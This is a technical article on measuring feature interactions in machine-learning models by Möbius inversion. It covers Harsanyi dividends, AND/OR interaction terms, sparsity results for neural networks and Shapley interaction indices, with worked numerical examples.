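# Decomposing feature interactions by Möbius inversion: Harsanyi dividends, Shapley interaction indices, functional ANOVA and partial information decomposition compared

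## Feature interactions, value functions and Möbius inversion

A feature interaction is an effect that two or more input features have together on a model's output, beyond their individual effects. Features can be words in a sentence, pixels in an image or columns in a table, and the same notion applies to components inside a model. Most tools for explaining a prediction give each feature a single score. They have no separate score for a joint effect, so they must split it among the features involved or leave it out.

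Other fields met this problem well before machine learning. Game theorists ask what a coalition of players earns beyond what its smaller groups earn. Geneticists speak of epistasis when the effect of one gene variant depends on another, and statisticians have cumulants. Forré and Jansma (2025), in *Möbius transforms and Shapley values for vector-valued functions*, treat these as different names for one idea, the contribution of a group that its smaller groups don't account for. Möbius inversion isolates this contribution by recovering separate contributions from cumulative totals.

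### Two inputs

Suppose a model has two inputs, each either off (0) or on (1), and its output is 2x₁ + 3x₂ + 4x₁x₂. With both inputs off the output is 0. The first input alone gives 2, the second alone gives 3, and the two together give 9. The separate effects add up to 5, which leaves 4 that belongs to neither input. Write v(1) for the output with only the first input on, v(12) for the output with both on and v(none) for the output with both off. The interaction is then the remainder

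$$v(12)-v(1)-v(2)+v(\text{none}).$$

The last term has a plus sign because the joint effect and both single effects are differences from v(none). The joint effect subtracts v(none) once, and subtracting the two single effects adds it back twice, which leaves one positive v(none).

By regrouping the terms, we can also read the remainder as the effect of the first input when the second is on, v(12) − v(2), minus its effect when the second is off, v(1) − v(none). Jansma (2025), in *A Mereological Approach to Higher-Order Structure in Complex Systems*, illustrates this with body height and two gene variants. The interaction between the variants is the effect of one variant in people who carry the other, minus its effect in people who do not. We can measure a person's height directly, but we generally have to compare people to estimate how many centimetres a variant adds.

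The sign of the remainder also shows whether features are complements or substitutes. Grabisch and Labreuche (2007), in *Derivative of functions over lattices*, consider a decision maker who judges objects by two criteria, where an object that meets neither scores 0 and an object that meets both scores 1. If an object that meets only one criterion scores 0, then v(1) = v(2) = 0 and the interaction is +1, so the criteria are complements. If it scores 1 whichever criterion it meets, then v(1) = v(2) = 1 and the interaction is −1, so the criteria are substitutes. The interaction is zero when each criterion adds a fixed amount to the score regardless of the other.

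Examples from language models are less tidy. *Learning to Understand* (2024) masks the word "never" in the sentence "Her acting never fails to impress", and a classifier's sentiment score drops to −0.96 because the remaining words form a complaint. Hardly any of that drop comes from "never" by itself, since the word matters here because it negates "fails".

### The value function

In the toy model, features could be switched off. To do the same for a real model, the analyst needs a value function v, which assigns a number v(S) to each subset S of the features. This number is the value of the model when only the features in S are available. The term comes from cooperative game theory, where S is a coalition of players and v(S) is the payoff it can secure. *Faith-Shap* (Tsai, Yeh and Ravikumar, 2022) describes the general recipe, which is to build v from a model, an input whose prediction needs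 explaining and, if necessary, the distribution of the data. There are many ways to do this.

A value function can measure something other than a prediction. *Unifying Feature-Based Explanations with Functional ANOVA and Cooperative Game Theory* (Fumagalli, Muschalik and colleagues, 2024) defines one value function as the model's output at a single data point, another as the variance of its output across the data, and a third as its expected loss with the sign reversed, so that a higher value means better performance. Age and blood pressure may interact in one of these but not in the others, because the three measure different things.

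Every value function also needs a masking rule, which determines what the model receives for the features outside S, because a trained model usually requires a value for every feature. *Aumann-SHAP* (2026) takes two complete inputs, a baseline and a counterfactual, and for each S builds a mixed input with the counterfactual's values on S and the baseline's values everywhere else. Then v(S) is the model's output on the mixed input minus its output on the baseline, so v(none) is zero and v(all features) is the whole change to be explained. Other rules average over the data instead of using a fixed baseline. A different rule gives a different v, which may change every interaction computed from it.

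### Interaction in context

With three or more features, the interaction of a pair can depend on what else is present. The discrete derivative handles this. For one feature i and a context T, a set of other features already available, it is the gain from adding i:

$$\Delta_i v(T)=v(T\cup i)-v(T).$$

For a larger set S, one applies the operation once for each member of S. Two applications give the pair formula again, now with T in the background:

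$$\Delta_{\{i,j\}}v(T)=v(T\cup\{i,j\})-v(T\cup i)-v(T\cup j)+v(T).$$

In general the result is an alternating sum over the subsets L of S,

$$\Delta_S v(T)=\sum_{L\subseteq S}(-1)^{|S|-|L|}\,v(T\cup L),$$

where |S| is the number of features in S. A positive value for a pair means that adding i raises what j contributes in context T, as Tsai and colleagues explain, and a negative value means that it lowers it.

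In a majority vote among three features, the interaction between two of them changes sign depending on whether the third is present. Let v(S) be 1 when S contains at least two of the three features and 0 otherwise. With feature 3 absent, features 1 and 2 are complements because both are needed for a majority, and their derivative is 1 − 0 − 0 + 0 = 1. With feature 3 present, they are substitutes because either one completes the majority, and the derivative is 1 − 1 − 1 + 0 = −1. Summarizing the pair with a single number therefore requires picking a context or averaging over several, and much of the disagreement between interaction measures comes from this choice.

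### Orders, lattices and the Möbius function

The derivatives describe interactions one context at a time. Möbius inversion instead treats every v(S) as the sum of contributions m(T) from all the subsets T of S, and solves for those contributions.

The simplest case is a rain gauge that nobody empties. Its reading on day n is the total rain so far, so the rain on day n alone is that day's reading minus the previous day's. One subtraction is enough because days follow one another in a single sequence. Subsets of features are only partially ordered by inclusion. For example, {1} and {2} are both contained in {1, 2}, but neither contains the other. A partial order is a relation ≤ with three properties: every element is ≤ itself, two different elements are never each ≤ the other, and a ≤ b together with b ≤ c gives a ≤ c. It is called partial because some pairs of elements may not be comparable.

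A lattice is a partial order in which any two elements have a greatest lower bound and a least upper bound. For subsets ordered by inclusion, these are the intersection and the union. The lattice of subsets has the shape of a cube with one dimension per feature, so two features give a square and three give an ordinary cube. The empty set and the full set are at opposite corners.

Two functions do the accounting on such an order. The zeta function ζ(x, y) equals 1 if x ≤ y and 0 otherwise, and it records which contributions go into which total. The Möbius function μ(x, y) undoes the summation. Its definition is recursive:

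$$\mu(x,x)=1,\qquad \mu(x,y)=-\sum_{x\le z<y}\mu(x,z)\quad\text{if }x<y,$$

and μ(x, y) = 0 when x ≤ y does not hold. The inversion theorem, in the form that Rota (1964), in *On the Foundations of Combinatorial Theory I. Theory of Möbius Functions*, made standard, then reads

$$v(y)=\sum_{x\le y}m(x)\ \text{ for all }y\quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad m(y)=\sum_{x\le y}\mu(x,y)\,v(x)\ \text{ for all }y.$$

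Rota's Möbius inversion formula requires only a partially ordered set with finitely many elements between any two given ones, plus a condition that keeps the sums finite. The subsets of a finite set of features, ordered by inclusion, meet both requirements.

Möbius inversion works because ζ can be written as an invertible matrix of zeros and ones. If smaller elements are listed before larger ones, the matrix is triangular with ones along the diagonal, and every such matrix has an inverse. Here the inverse is μ. Summing the contributions means multiplying them by ζ, so multiplying the totals by μ recovers the contributions, and only one set of contributions can produce the given totals.

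Möbius published the inversion in 1832 for whole numbers ordered by divisibility. Rota credits Louis Weisner with the first coherent version for partial orders, Philip Hall with an independent rediscovery and Morgan Ward with the fully general statement, and remarks that none of them pursued its implications for combinatorics. Rota's contribution was to treat the theorem as a "difference calculus" for any partially ordered set, with μ acting as the difference operator. For the whole numbers in their usual order, the formula reduces to the rain-gauge subtraction.

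### The inversion on two and three features

On two features the recursion takes a few lines. It starts from μ(none, none) = 1. Between the empty set and {1} there is nothing else, so μ(none, 1) = −1, and likewise μ(none, 2) = −1. For the full pair, μ(none, 12) = −(1 − 1 − 1) = 1. Starting from the single features instead gives μ(1, 12) = μ(2, 12) = −1. Putting these into the theorem yields

$$m(12)=v(12)-v(1)-v(2)+v(\text{none}),$$

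which is the remainder from the two-input model. There the inversion returns m(1) = 2, m(2) = 3 and m(12) = 4, the coefficients in the model's formula.

With three features, there are three single features and three pairs below the full set, so μ(none, 123) = −(1 − 3 + 3) = −1. The other values follow in the same way, and the contribution of the triple is

$$m(123)=v(123)-v(12)-v(13)-v(23)+v(1)+v(2)+v(3)-v(\text{none}).$$

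For any number of features, μ(T, S) is −1 raised to the power |S| − |T| whenever T is a subset of S. Rota derives this from the structure of the subset lattice, which is a product of two-element chains, one for each feature. The two elements are the feature's absence and presence, and the chain's Möbius function is −1 from absent to present and 1 from either state to itself. The Möbius function of a product is the product of the Möbius functions, so each feature in S but not in T contributes a factor of −1. Möbius inversion with these signs is the inclusion-exclusion principle used in counting problems.

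Applied to the majority vote, the inversion gives the following.

| Subset | v | m |
|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | 0 |
| any single feature | 0 | 0 |
| any pair | 1 | 1 |
| all three | 1 | −2 |

The triple contributes −2, even though the vote is never negative, because the three pairs contribute 1 each, for a total of 3, and the full vote is worth only 1. A negative contribution from a large group often arises because the contributions of the smaller groups within it add up to more than the large group's value.

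Grabisch and Labreuche proved, for a class of lattices that includes the lattice of subsets, that the discrete derivative of S in context T is the sum of the contributions m over all sets that contain S and lie within S ∪ T. In the majority vote, the derivative of features 1 and 2 with feature 3 present is m(12) + m(123) = 1 − 2 = −1, as before. When the context is empty, the sum contains only m(S), so m(S) is the derivative of S with no other features present.

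That puts a preference for the empty context into the definition. Fumagalli and colleagues pair the Möbius transform with the co-Möbius transform, the derivative of S with every other feature present. For features 1 and 2 in the majority vote, the co-Möbius value is −1 where the Möbius value is +1. Galas and Sakhanenko (2016), in *Multivariate information measures*, describe two corresponding operators on the lattice, one summing over subsets with the empty set as its reference and the other summing over supersets with the full set as its reference. There is no mathematical reason to prefer either direction. Analysts choose between them, perhaps without noticing, when they decide whether to add words to a blank input or delete words from the whole sentence.

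### Parts and wholes

Rota's theorem applies to any suitable partial order, not only to subsets ordered by inclusion. Jansma builds on this to argue that the choice of how to divide a system into parts fully determines its interactions through Möbius inversion. Jansma calls such a division, together with its order, a mereology, after the branch of philosophy that studies parts and wholes. Two people who divide the same system differently will get different interactions, which Jansma regards as equally valid.

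Statistics provides the clearest evidence that the result of Möbius inversion depends on the order used. A mixed moment is the average of a product of several random variables, and inversion splits it into contributions from groups of those variables. Inverting over subsets leads to the central moments. Inverting over partitions, which sort all the variables into non-overlapping blocks, leads to the cumulants. The Möbius function is different for partitions: a partition into k blocks gets the coefficient (−1)^(k−1) · (k−1)! in the contribution of the undivided set. Central moments and cumulants coincide for up to three variables and differ from four onward.

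The thesis needs a qualification, because interactions depend on the quantity being decomposed as well as on the parts. Let v(none) = 1, v(1) = 2, v(2) = 3 and v(12) = 6. The interaction is 6 − 2 − 3 + 1 = 2. After taking logarithms, it is log 6 − log 2 − log 3 + log 1 = 0. The features and the lattice are the same in both calculations, and only the scale of the output differs. This choice of scale arises in machine learning, where the same classifier can report a probability or a log-odds score.

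In information theory, for example, inverting the entropy of sets of variables, a measure of their uncertainty, over the subset lattice gives mutual information, up to a sign that depends on convention. Jansma (2023), in *Higher-Order Interactions and their Duals Reveal Synergy and Logical Dependence Beyond Shannon-Information*, inverts the logarithm of the probability of individual states over the same lattice and gets another kind of interaction. Together with their duals, which measure the same effects against a different background state, these interactions uniquely identify each of six two-input logic gates, whereas mutual information and its dual do not. The quantity being inverted and the partial order therefore jointly determine the interactions, which is also how the 2025 paper states its formal result.

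Möbius inversion works for any value function on n features, turning one list of 2ⁿ numbers into another, so a successful inversion is no evidence that the chosen parts are the right ones. Jansma concedes that the interactions are only as justified as the division into parts, and that they may turn out to be neither real nor useful. Jansma adds that the quantity must exist for every element of the order. Flocking and temperature therefore cannot be decomposed this way, because a single bird does not flock and a single water molecule has no temperature. Machine-learning models seem to avoid this limit because a masked model still returns a number, but whether that number means anything when most of the input's features are blanked out depends on the masking rule.

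Möbius inversion also works without a lattice. Forré and Jansma extend it to directed acyclic multigraphs, which are networks of arrows without loops in which several arrows may join the same two nodes. A node's contribution is its value minus the contributions of all its ancestors, the same subtraction as on subsets. The values can also be vectors, so the inversion can be applied to all of a model's outputs at once.

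### Four families and one example

Four families of methods apply this scheme to models and data, and they differ in what they sum and over which ordered set. Harsanyi dividends, named after the game theorist John Harsanyi, are the m(S) of a value function, with one number for each subset and the subsets ordered by inclusion. Shapley interaction indices start from the same numbers and lattice and take weighted averages of the discrete derivatives over contexts. Functional ANOVA (analysis of variance) keeps the lattice but replaces the number v(S) with a function of the features in S, or with the variance of that function. Fumagalli and colleagues point out that its terms and the dividends are both special cases of Rota's formula. Partial information decomposition sums pieces of the information that several sources give about a target. Its ordered set is larger and consists of antichains,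 which are collections of sets of sources in which no set contains another.

Three features, A, B and C, are enough to show how the families differ. Let v(none) = 0, and let the other values be as follows.

| Available features | v |
|---|---|
| A | 2 |
| B | 2 |
| C | 1 |
| A, B | 2 |
| A, C | 6 |
| B, C | 6 |
| A, B, C | 6 |

A and B are interchangeable. Either one alone gives 2, and both together still give 2. C alone gives 1, but adding it to A, to B or to both raises the value from 2 to 6.

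## Harsanyi dividends: one number for every subset of features

The values of A, B and C overlap. The 6 for A and C together includes the 2 that A gives alone and the 1 that C gives alone, so only the remaining 3 belongs to the pair. The Harsanyi dividend m(S) is this remainder, computed for every subset. John Harsanyi introduced it in 1963 in a bargaining model for cooperative games. Chen, Lou and colleagues (2023), in *HarsanyiNet*, define it recursively, by subtracting from v(S) the dividends of all smaller sets inside S:

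$$m(S)=v(S)-\sum_{T\subsetneq S}m(T).$$

The recursion starts from m(none) = v(none), which is 0 in the example. The single features have dividends m(A) = 2, m(B) = 2 and m(C) = 1. For the pairs, m(AB) = 2 − 2 − 2 = −2, while m(AC) and m(BC) are both 6 − 2 − 1 = 3. These six dividends add up to 9, but v(ABC) is 6, so m(ABC) = 6 − 9 = −3.

By the inversion theorem, the dividends are the only coefficients whose sums over subsets return v. Ren, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Defining and Quantifying the Emergence of Sparse Concepts in DNNs*, prove this by induction on the size of S, since each new equation leaves only m(S) to be determined. Written out, the dividend is the alternating sum

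$$m(S)=\sum_{L\subseteq S}(-1)^{|S|-|L|}\,v(L).$$

### Dividends as AND terms

A dividend enters the total only when every feature in its set is available. Let a, b and c be 1 when the corresponding feature is available and 0 when it is not. The example then becomes a polynomial with the dividends as coefficients:

$$v=2a+2b+c-2ab+3ac+3bc-3abc.$$

Each product works as an AND condition, since it equals 1 only if all its factors do. Ren, Li and colleagues illustrate this with the sentence "sit down and take it easy". The words "take", "it" and "easy" together mean "calm down", and masking any one of them removes the phrase's contribution. Ren, Li and colleagues call such terms causal patterns, where "causal" refers to how a network's output depends on its input, not to causes in the world.

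Interchangeable features produce negative terms. A and B each give 2, and 2a + 2b would count 4 when both are available, so −2ab subtracts the duplicate. Likewise, when C is also present, 3ac and 3bc count one effect twice, and −3abc corrects for it. Adding a feature never lowers the value in this example, so the −3 does not mean that the three features interfere with one another.

The number of corrections can grow exponentially with the number of features. Suppose a function outputs 1 when at least one of k features is present and 0 otherwise. Each of the 2^k − 1 non-empty subsets then has a dividend of +1 if its size is odd and −1 if its size is even. For ten features, that makes 1,023 terms.

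The dividends describe how a network's output responds to masking. In an ordinary network they belong to no particular neuron, and the network need not contain anything that computes these AND terms. Chen and colleagues built an architecture whose hidden units do compute them. Each unit falls to zero when any feature it depends on is masked, so it has exactly one non-zero dividend.

### Dual coefficients and OR terms

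The co-Möbius transform returns the dual coefficients, which measure the effect of deleting features from the full input instead of adding them to an empty one. In the example, deleting A from the full input changes nothing because B is still there, so A's dual coefficient is 0, although its dividend is 2. Deleting both A and B lowers the value from 6 to 1, and the pair's dual coefficient is 6 − 6 − 6 + 1 = −5.

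Li and Zhang (2023), in *Defining and Quantifying AND-OR Interactions for Faithful and Concise Explanation of DNNs*, use the same deletions to define OR terms. An OR term contributes if at least one of its features is available. Their example is a film review with the words "boring" and "disappointing", either of which is enough to make it negative. With N for the full set of features, the OR coefficient of a non-empty set is

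$$m_{\text{OR}}(S)=-\sum_{L\subseteq S}(-1)^{|S|-|L|}\,v(N\setminus L).$$

The OR coefficient is the dual coefficient with its sign reversed for sets of even size. Li and Zhang prove that these are the only OR coefficients that reproduce v on every subset, just as the dividends are the only AND coefficients that do.

| Subset | v | Dividend | Dual coefficient | OR coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
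| A | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| C | 1 | 1 | 4 | 4 |
| A, B | 2 | −2 | −5 | 5 |
| A, C | 6 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| B, C | 6 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| A, B, C | 6 | −3 | −3 | −3 |

Since a model may contain both kinds of relation, Li and Zhang split v into a part that AND terms explain and a part that OR terms explain. They look for the split with the smallest sum of absolute coefficients, a standard way to favor explanations with few terms. They also let the reconstruction miss each output by up to 5% of the difference between v(N) and v(none), which shortens the explanation further.

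In the example, a single OR term of 2 for "A or B" replaces the dividends 2, 2 and −2 of A, B and their pair. C keeps its dividend of 1. The effect "C and at least one of A and B" is neither a pure AND nor a pure OR, so it still needs three AND terms, with coefficients 3, 3 and −3. The OR term therefore reduces the number of terms from seven to five and the sum of the absolute coefficients from 16 to 12.

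However, the OR coefficients alone also add up to 12 in absolute value, with only three terms. No other mixture has a total below 12, so the criterion does not distinguish between an account in which C gates A and B and one in which the presence of A or B adds 5, C adds 4 and the presence of any feature subtracts 3. Mixing AND and OR terms makes the decomposition non-unique, because there are about twice as many coefficients as values to reproduce.

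### What the axioms add

Ren, Li and colleagues show that the dividends satisfy seven axioms from game theory. Five of them hold equally well for the OR coefficients.

| Axiom | Requirement | Holds for OR coefficients |
|---|---|---|
| Efficiency | All coefficients, including that of the empty set, add up to v(N) | Yes |
| Linearity | If two value functions add up, so do their coefficients | Yes |
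| Dummy | A feature that adds the same amount in every context has no interactions | Yes |
| Symmetry | Two features with the same effect in every context have equal coefficients with any other features | Yes |
| Anonymity | Renaming the features changes nothing else | Yes |
| Recursion | The coefficient of S plus feature i is that of S with i present minus that of S with i absent | No |
| Interaction distribution | A function that is c when all of T is available, and 0 otherwise, has a single coefficient, c for T | No |

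The dividends are the only AND coefficients that reproduce v, and all seven properties follow from their formula, so the properties are not additional evidence for the dividends. Efficiency, for example, is the reconstruction equation for the full set.

Any value function is a weighted sum of the functions described by the interaction distribution axiom, so this axiom and linearity together force the coefficients to be the dividends. If the axiom instead gave a single coefficient to functions that are c when any member of T is available, linearity would force the OR coefficients. The formula therefore depends on what the analyst counts as a pure interaction. *Distributing Synergy Functions* (2023) starts by asking whether the product x₁x₂ is purely an interaction of x₁ and x₂. If it is, a sound method should assign nothing to any other set. The dividends also underlie other measures, such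 as the Shapley value, which divides each dividend equally among the features in its set.

### Sparse dividends in trained networks

Ren, Li and colleagues compared how well several explanation methods reproduce a model's outputs on masked inputs. Shapley values had a squared error of 125.5 for a five-layer network trained on television news data, while the dividends' errors across the tests were mostly around 10⁻¹¹ or less. Errors that small come from rounding. Dividends reproduce any value function exactly, so they would have matched the outputs just as closely if the outputs had been random numbers.

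A list of 1,024 dividends for ten features explains little if all of them matter, so it is useful to check whether most are close to zero. Random outputs give dividends that are mostly far from zero. If every output carries independent noise of variance 1, the dividend of a ten-feature set sums 1,024 noise terms and has a standard deviation of 32. Sparse dividends would therefore show that the outputs have some structure.

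Quanshi Zhang's group at Shanghai Jiao Tong University has run most of these experiments. Ren, Li and colleagues began with networks for text, images and tables, and found that 10 to 100 dividends were usually enough to approximate the output on every masked version of an input. They also trained networks to imitate functions they had written with known AND and OR terms. The largest dividends overlapped with the true terms by 0.97 or 0.98 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.87 and 0.90 for the best competing measure.

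Three later studies tested more kinds of models. *Does a Neural Network Really Encode Symbolic Concepts?* (Li and Zhang, 2023) tested networks for tables, images and point clouds (objects represented by points in space). *Where We Have Arrived in Proving the Emergence of Sparse Interaction Primitives* (Ren, Gao and colleagues, 2023) tested language models on 1,000 sentences from a reading-comprehension dataset. *Mathematical Principles and Experimental Discoveries of the Emergence of Symbolic Patterns* (Zhang, Ren and Lou, 2026) applied the AND-OR version to newer language models and to image and point-cloud networks.

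| Study | Networks | Features | Masking | Salient terms per input |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Li and Zhang | Fully connected, image and point-cloud networks | Table columns, image regions, 8–10 object parts | Mean value, zero for digits, center of the point cloud | About 20–80 |
| Ren, Gao and colleagues | OPT-1.3B, LLaMA-7B, Aquila-7B | 10 words | Fixed baseline values | 29, 51 and 30 on average |
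| Zhang and colleagues | VGG and ResNet, Qwen2.5, DeepSeek-R1 distillations, Phi-4, PointNet | 10 image blocks, 10 words or phrases, 9 object parts | Fixed baseline vector, center of the point cloud | 10–79 on average, AND and OR together |

For the counts in the first two rows, a dividend is salient if its absolute value exceeds 5% of the largest one for the same input. Zhang and colleagues instead set the threshold at 2% of the average effect of unmasking the whole input. They found that the number of salient terms stayed fairly stable as the language models grew from 0.5 to 14 billion parameters.

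Zhang and colleagues reproduced the outputs on all masked inputs with an R² of 0.997, where 1 is a perfect fit, using only the 100 largest terms and a constant. This is good evidence that the explanation can be short, but weaker evidence for interactions, since a model that added up ten separate effects would need only ten terms.

The AND-OR version finds sparse terms partly because it is optimized for sparsity. *Defining and Extracting generalizable interaction primitives from DNNs* (2024) compared an optimized version with plain dividends, after duplicating every dividend so that both methods had the same number of terms. The optimized terms were sparser and transferred better between networks. The better transfer matters more, because the optimization aimed for sparsity.

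### Transfer across inputs and models

Li and Zhang raise the strongest objection to their own group's earlier work, which is that a dividend may be "just a mathematical transformation" of the output. They reply that real patterns should recur, and they test for recurrence in three ways.

They first looked for recurrence across inputs by collecting the sets that were most often salient in each category. A dictionary of 30 to 100 such sets usually covered more than 60% to 80% of an individual input's salient dividends when the threshold was raised to 10% of the largest dividend. The signs were also consistent. Weighted by frequency, a set usually pushed the classification in its majority direction in more than 80% of the inputs where it was salient, compared with a minimum possible figure of 50%. In 2026, Zhang and colleagues found that dictionaries of 100 AND-OR terms covered 83.0% of the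 salient terms for faces with eyeglasses and 68.7% for motorbikes.

Li and Zhang next tested whether networks trained for the same task share salient sets. Between 50% and 95% of one network's salient sets were also salient in another, and the share rose as they restricted the comparison to stronger dividends. For randomly chosen sets, the share was usually below 5%. That baseline is rather easy to beat, because about two-thirds of all subsets of ten features have four to six members, whereas Zhang and colleagues found the greatest overlap between language models for single features and pairs.

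Networks that rely on the same feature sets can still give those sets dividends of different sizes. Ren, Li and colleagues trained pairs of five-layer networks with the same architecture from different random starting points and compared the sizes of all their dividends. On a scale where 1 means identical sizes, the similarity was only 0.37, 0.25 and 0.38 on three tabular datasets. Adversarial training, which uses inputs altered to mislead the networks, raised the similarity to 0.50, 0.47 and 0.63 and made the dividends sparser.

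Li and Zhang's most convincing tests are those in which transfer fails. They trained networks on data with a growing share of random labels and, in a separate test, with increasing noise in the inputs. In both cases the dictionaries covered fewer salient dividends and the signs became less consistent. Reconstruction stays exact however noisy the data are, so transfer must depend on what the network has learned. In a third test they colored all birds blue and all backgrounds red. Networks trained on these images could rely on color alone, and sets of several image patches accounted for little of the total strength.

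Zhang and colleagues connect the dividends to generalization. They trained one image network on each half of a dataset and found that more than 70% of single-feature effects appeared in both networks, but only about a third of six-feature effects did. The effects of larger sets also grew stronger late in training, when the network began to overfit. These differences would be hard to explain if the dividends were only an arithmetic rearrangement of the outputs.

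### The sparsity theorem

Ren, Gao and colleagues also tried to prove that dividends must be sparse. Let ū(k) be the average of v(S) − v(none) over all sets S of k features. They make three assumptions:

1. No set of more than M features has a non-zero dividend.
2. The average output ū(k) never falls as k increases.
3. Masking does not reduce the average too sharply: for some constant p > 0, ū(k′) ≥ (k′/k)^p ū(k) whenever k′ ≤ k.

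These assumptions mostly concern averages, and averages determine only the sum of all dividends of each size. To get from a sum to a count, the proof needs to know how far positive and negative dividends cancel. Let η_k be the sum of all dividends of size k divided by the sum of their absolute values. The number of dividends of size k whose absolute value is at least τ is then at most of the order of

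$$\frac{n^{\,p+\delta}}{\tau\,|\eta_k|},$$

where δ is a correction that depends on the function. If p and δ are small and cancellation is limited, this grows much more slowly with n than the number of subsets.

In the three language models, p was between about 0.9 and 1.5. The theorem's upper bound averaged 198, 293 and 184 salient dividends out of 1,024, several times the 29, 51 and 30 that the models had. The second assumption held for 84.5% to 89.9% of the sentences. The remaining sentences had more salient dividends, for example 80 instead of 51 in LLaMA-7B, but were still sparse, which the theorem can't explain.

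The first assumption is weak in this comparison because Ren, Gao and colleagues set M to 9 for ten features, which rules out only one of the 1,024 subsets. For example, a function that is 1 if at least one of the first nine features is available and 0 otherwise satisfies all three assumptions with M = 9, yet 511 of its dividends are +1 or −1. The bound allows such a function because the assumptions put no fixed limit on δ. They guarantee sparsity only together with further conditions on δ and on cancellation, and probably a much smaller M.

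Ren, Gao and colleagues list OR relations, noise, periodic functions and parity as cases where dividends are not sparse. Parity is an extreme case. It equals 1 when the number of available features is odd and 0 when it is even, yet its ten-feature dividend is −512. The researchers argue that such tasks are unlike ordinary classification, and that a large OR relation, such as recognizing the sky from any blue patch, can be treated as one concept and removed first.

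The later AND-OR theory includes that remedy because it can write an OR relation as a single term. Zhang and colleagues drop the limit on M and keep two criteria. The average output must rise as more features become available, and its rate of increase must not change abruptly. Their bound also depends on how much the effects cancel, which they measured rather than derived. The ratio of net to absolute effects averaged 0.376 in language models and 0.247 in image networks. To estimate the bound's typical size, they sampled 10,000 possible sequences of averages for each setting and reported the 95th percentile, so the worst case may be larger. *Reconciling Contradictory Views on the Effectiveness of SFT in LLMs* (2026), a study of fine-tuning, still relies on the three older conditions. It defends the limit on M by arguing that well-trained networks are unlikely to learn extremely complex, overfitted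 patterns.

### Baselines, grouping and thresholds

The same function can have sparse or dense dividends depending on the masking rule. Ren, Zhou and colleagues (2021), in *Can We Faithfully Represent Absence States to Compute Shapley Values*, give the example of (x₁ − 2)(x₂ − 3) at the input x₁ = 3, x₂ = 4. If masking sets the features to 2 and 3, the only non-zero dividend is 1, for the pair. If masking sets both to 1, the dividends are 2 for the empty set, −4 and −3 for the single features and 6 for the pair. They prove that, for a product of this kind, m′ wrong baseline values can turn one term into as many as 2^m′.

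Their remedy is to learn the baseline that gives the simplest set of dividends. They also scored common masking rules by how much of the original effects remain after masking and how many new effects the masking creates, with lower scores being better. No common rule was best throughout. Mean values scored 0.30 on handwritten digits, better than blurring or sampling from the conditional distribution, but 0.80 on small color photographs, worse than both. The learned baselines scored 0.22 on the digits and 0.12 on the photographs.

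A learned baseline is reasonable if the network consists of a few AND terms, because the correct baseline then reveals them. But the sparsity experiments are meant to test whether the network has this form, and baselines chosen for sparsity cannot provide independent evidence that it does. Ren, Li and colleagues limit this problem by starting each feature's baseline at the feature's mean and letting it move only slightly. The later experiments avoid the problem by using fixed baselines.

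Grouping features can have an equally large effect. If we merge A and B into one feature G, then v(G) = 2, v(C) = 1 and v(GC) = 6. The dividends become 2, 1 and 3, and every negative term disappears. Exact computation requires all 2ⁿ masked inputs, so the experiments depend on such groupings, although sparse recovery algorithms try to avoid the need for every input. For language models, Zhang and colleagues selected meaningful phrases by hand. For images, they divided an early layer of the network into 25 blocks, used the ten most active as features and left the other 15 visible throughout. The "empty" input therefore still had more than half its blocks intact, and we may learn little from the dividends about how the network combines patches when most of the picture is missing.

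The number of salient terms also depends on the threshold. When the threshold is 5% of the largest dividend, a single dominant effect can raise it above many other dividends that are no smaller than before. With 1,024 dividends, hundreds of terms just under 5% could add up to many times the largest one. The near-perfect fit from 100 terms makes this unlikely for the inputs that Zhang and colleagues tested, but a count of salient terms alone cannot rule it out.

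## Shapley interaction indices: compressing the dividends to a chosen order

Ten features have 1,023 dividends, and even a sparse explanation can need dozens of them. Shapley interaction indices instead shorten the list by limiting the size of the sets they score. The analyst chooses a maximum order k, often 2, and the index scores every set of up to k features. For ten features and k = 2, there are 10 single scores and 45 pair scores. The index includes the dividends of larger sets in the scores of these smaller sets, and indices differ mainly in how they do this.

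### The Shapley value

For k = 1 the standard choice is the Shapley value, which Lloyd Shapley proposed in 1953 for dividing a game's payoff among its players. Suppose the features become available one at a time in random order, and each gets credit for the change in v when it arrives. A feature's average credit over all orders is its Shapley value,

$$\phi(i)=\sum_{T\subseteq N\setminus i}\frac{|T|!\,(n-|T|-1)!}{n!}\,\Delta_i v(T),$$

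where N is the full set of n features. In the example with A, B and C, feature A comes first in a third of the orders and adds 2. In a sixth of the orders it comes second, after C, and adds 5. In the remaining half B is already there, and A adds nothing. The average is 2/3 + 5/6 = 1.5.

The dividends give the same result with less work. The dividend of a set R enters v when the last member of R arrives, and every member is equally likely to be last. Each member therefore gets an equal share:

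$$\phi(i)=\sum_{R\ni i}\frac{m(R)}{|R|}.$$

A gets its own 2, half of −2 and half of 3 from its two pairs, and a third of −3 from the triple, which again makes 1.5. B also gets 1.5, and C gets 1 + 3/2 + 3/2 − 1 = 3. The three values add up to v(ABC) = 6.

The Shapley value is the only single-feature score that satisfies linearity, symmetry, dummy and efficiency. But as Bordt and von Luxburg (2022) point out in *From Shapley Values to Generalized Additive Models and back*, Shapley values alone don't show whether a model consists of separate effects or complex interactions. A model that added 1.5, 1.5 and 3 would have the same Shapley values as the example, in which A and B duplicate each other. A feature can even have a Shapley value of zero because its interactions cancel.

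### Scores for groups

The same averaging works for groups if we replace the effect of one feature with the discrete derivative of a set. Fujimoto, Kojadinovic and Marichal, in *Axiomatic characterizations of probabilistic and cardinal-probabilistic interaction indices*, trace the idea to Guillermo Owen, who defined a score for pairs that Murofushi and Soneda rediscovered twenty years later. Michel Grabisch then extended it to sets of any size. The result is the Shapley interaction index,

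$$I(S)=\sum_{T\subseteq N\setminus S}\frac{|T|!\,(n-|T|-|S|)!}{(n-|S|+1)!}\,\Delta_S v(T)=\sum_{R\supseteq S}\frac{m(R)}{|R|-|S|+1}.$$

Grabisch, Marichal and Roubens give both forms in *Equivalent Representations of Set Functions*. The denominator on the right can be interpreted by treating the members of S as one unit that arrives together, as Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Agarwal (2020) mention in *The Shapley Taylor Interaction Index*. A set R that contains S then has |R| − |S| + 1 units, and its dividend counts toward S when S is the last unit to arrive.

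In the example, the pair AB scores −2 − 3/2 = −3.5, while AC and BC each score 3 − 3/2 = 1.5. The triple's score equals its dividend of −3, and each single feature's score equals its Shapley value.

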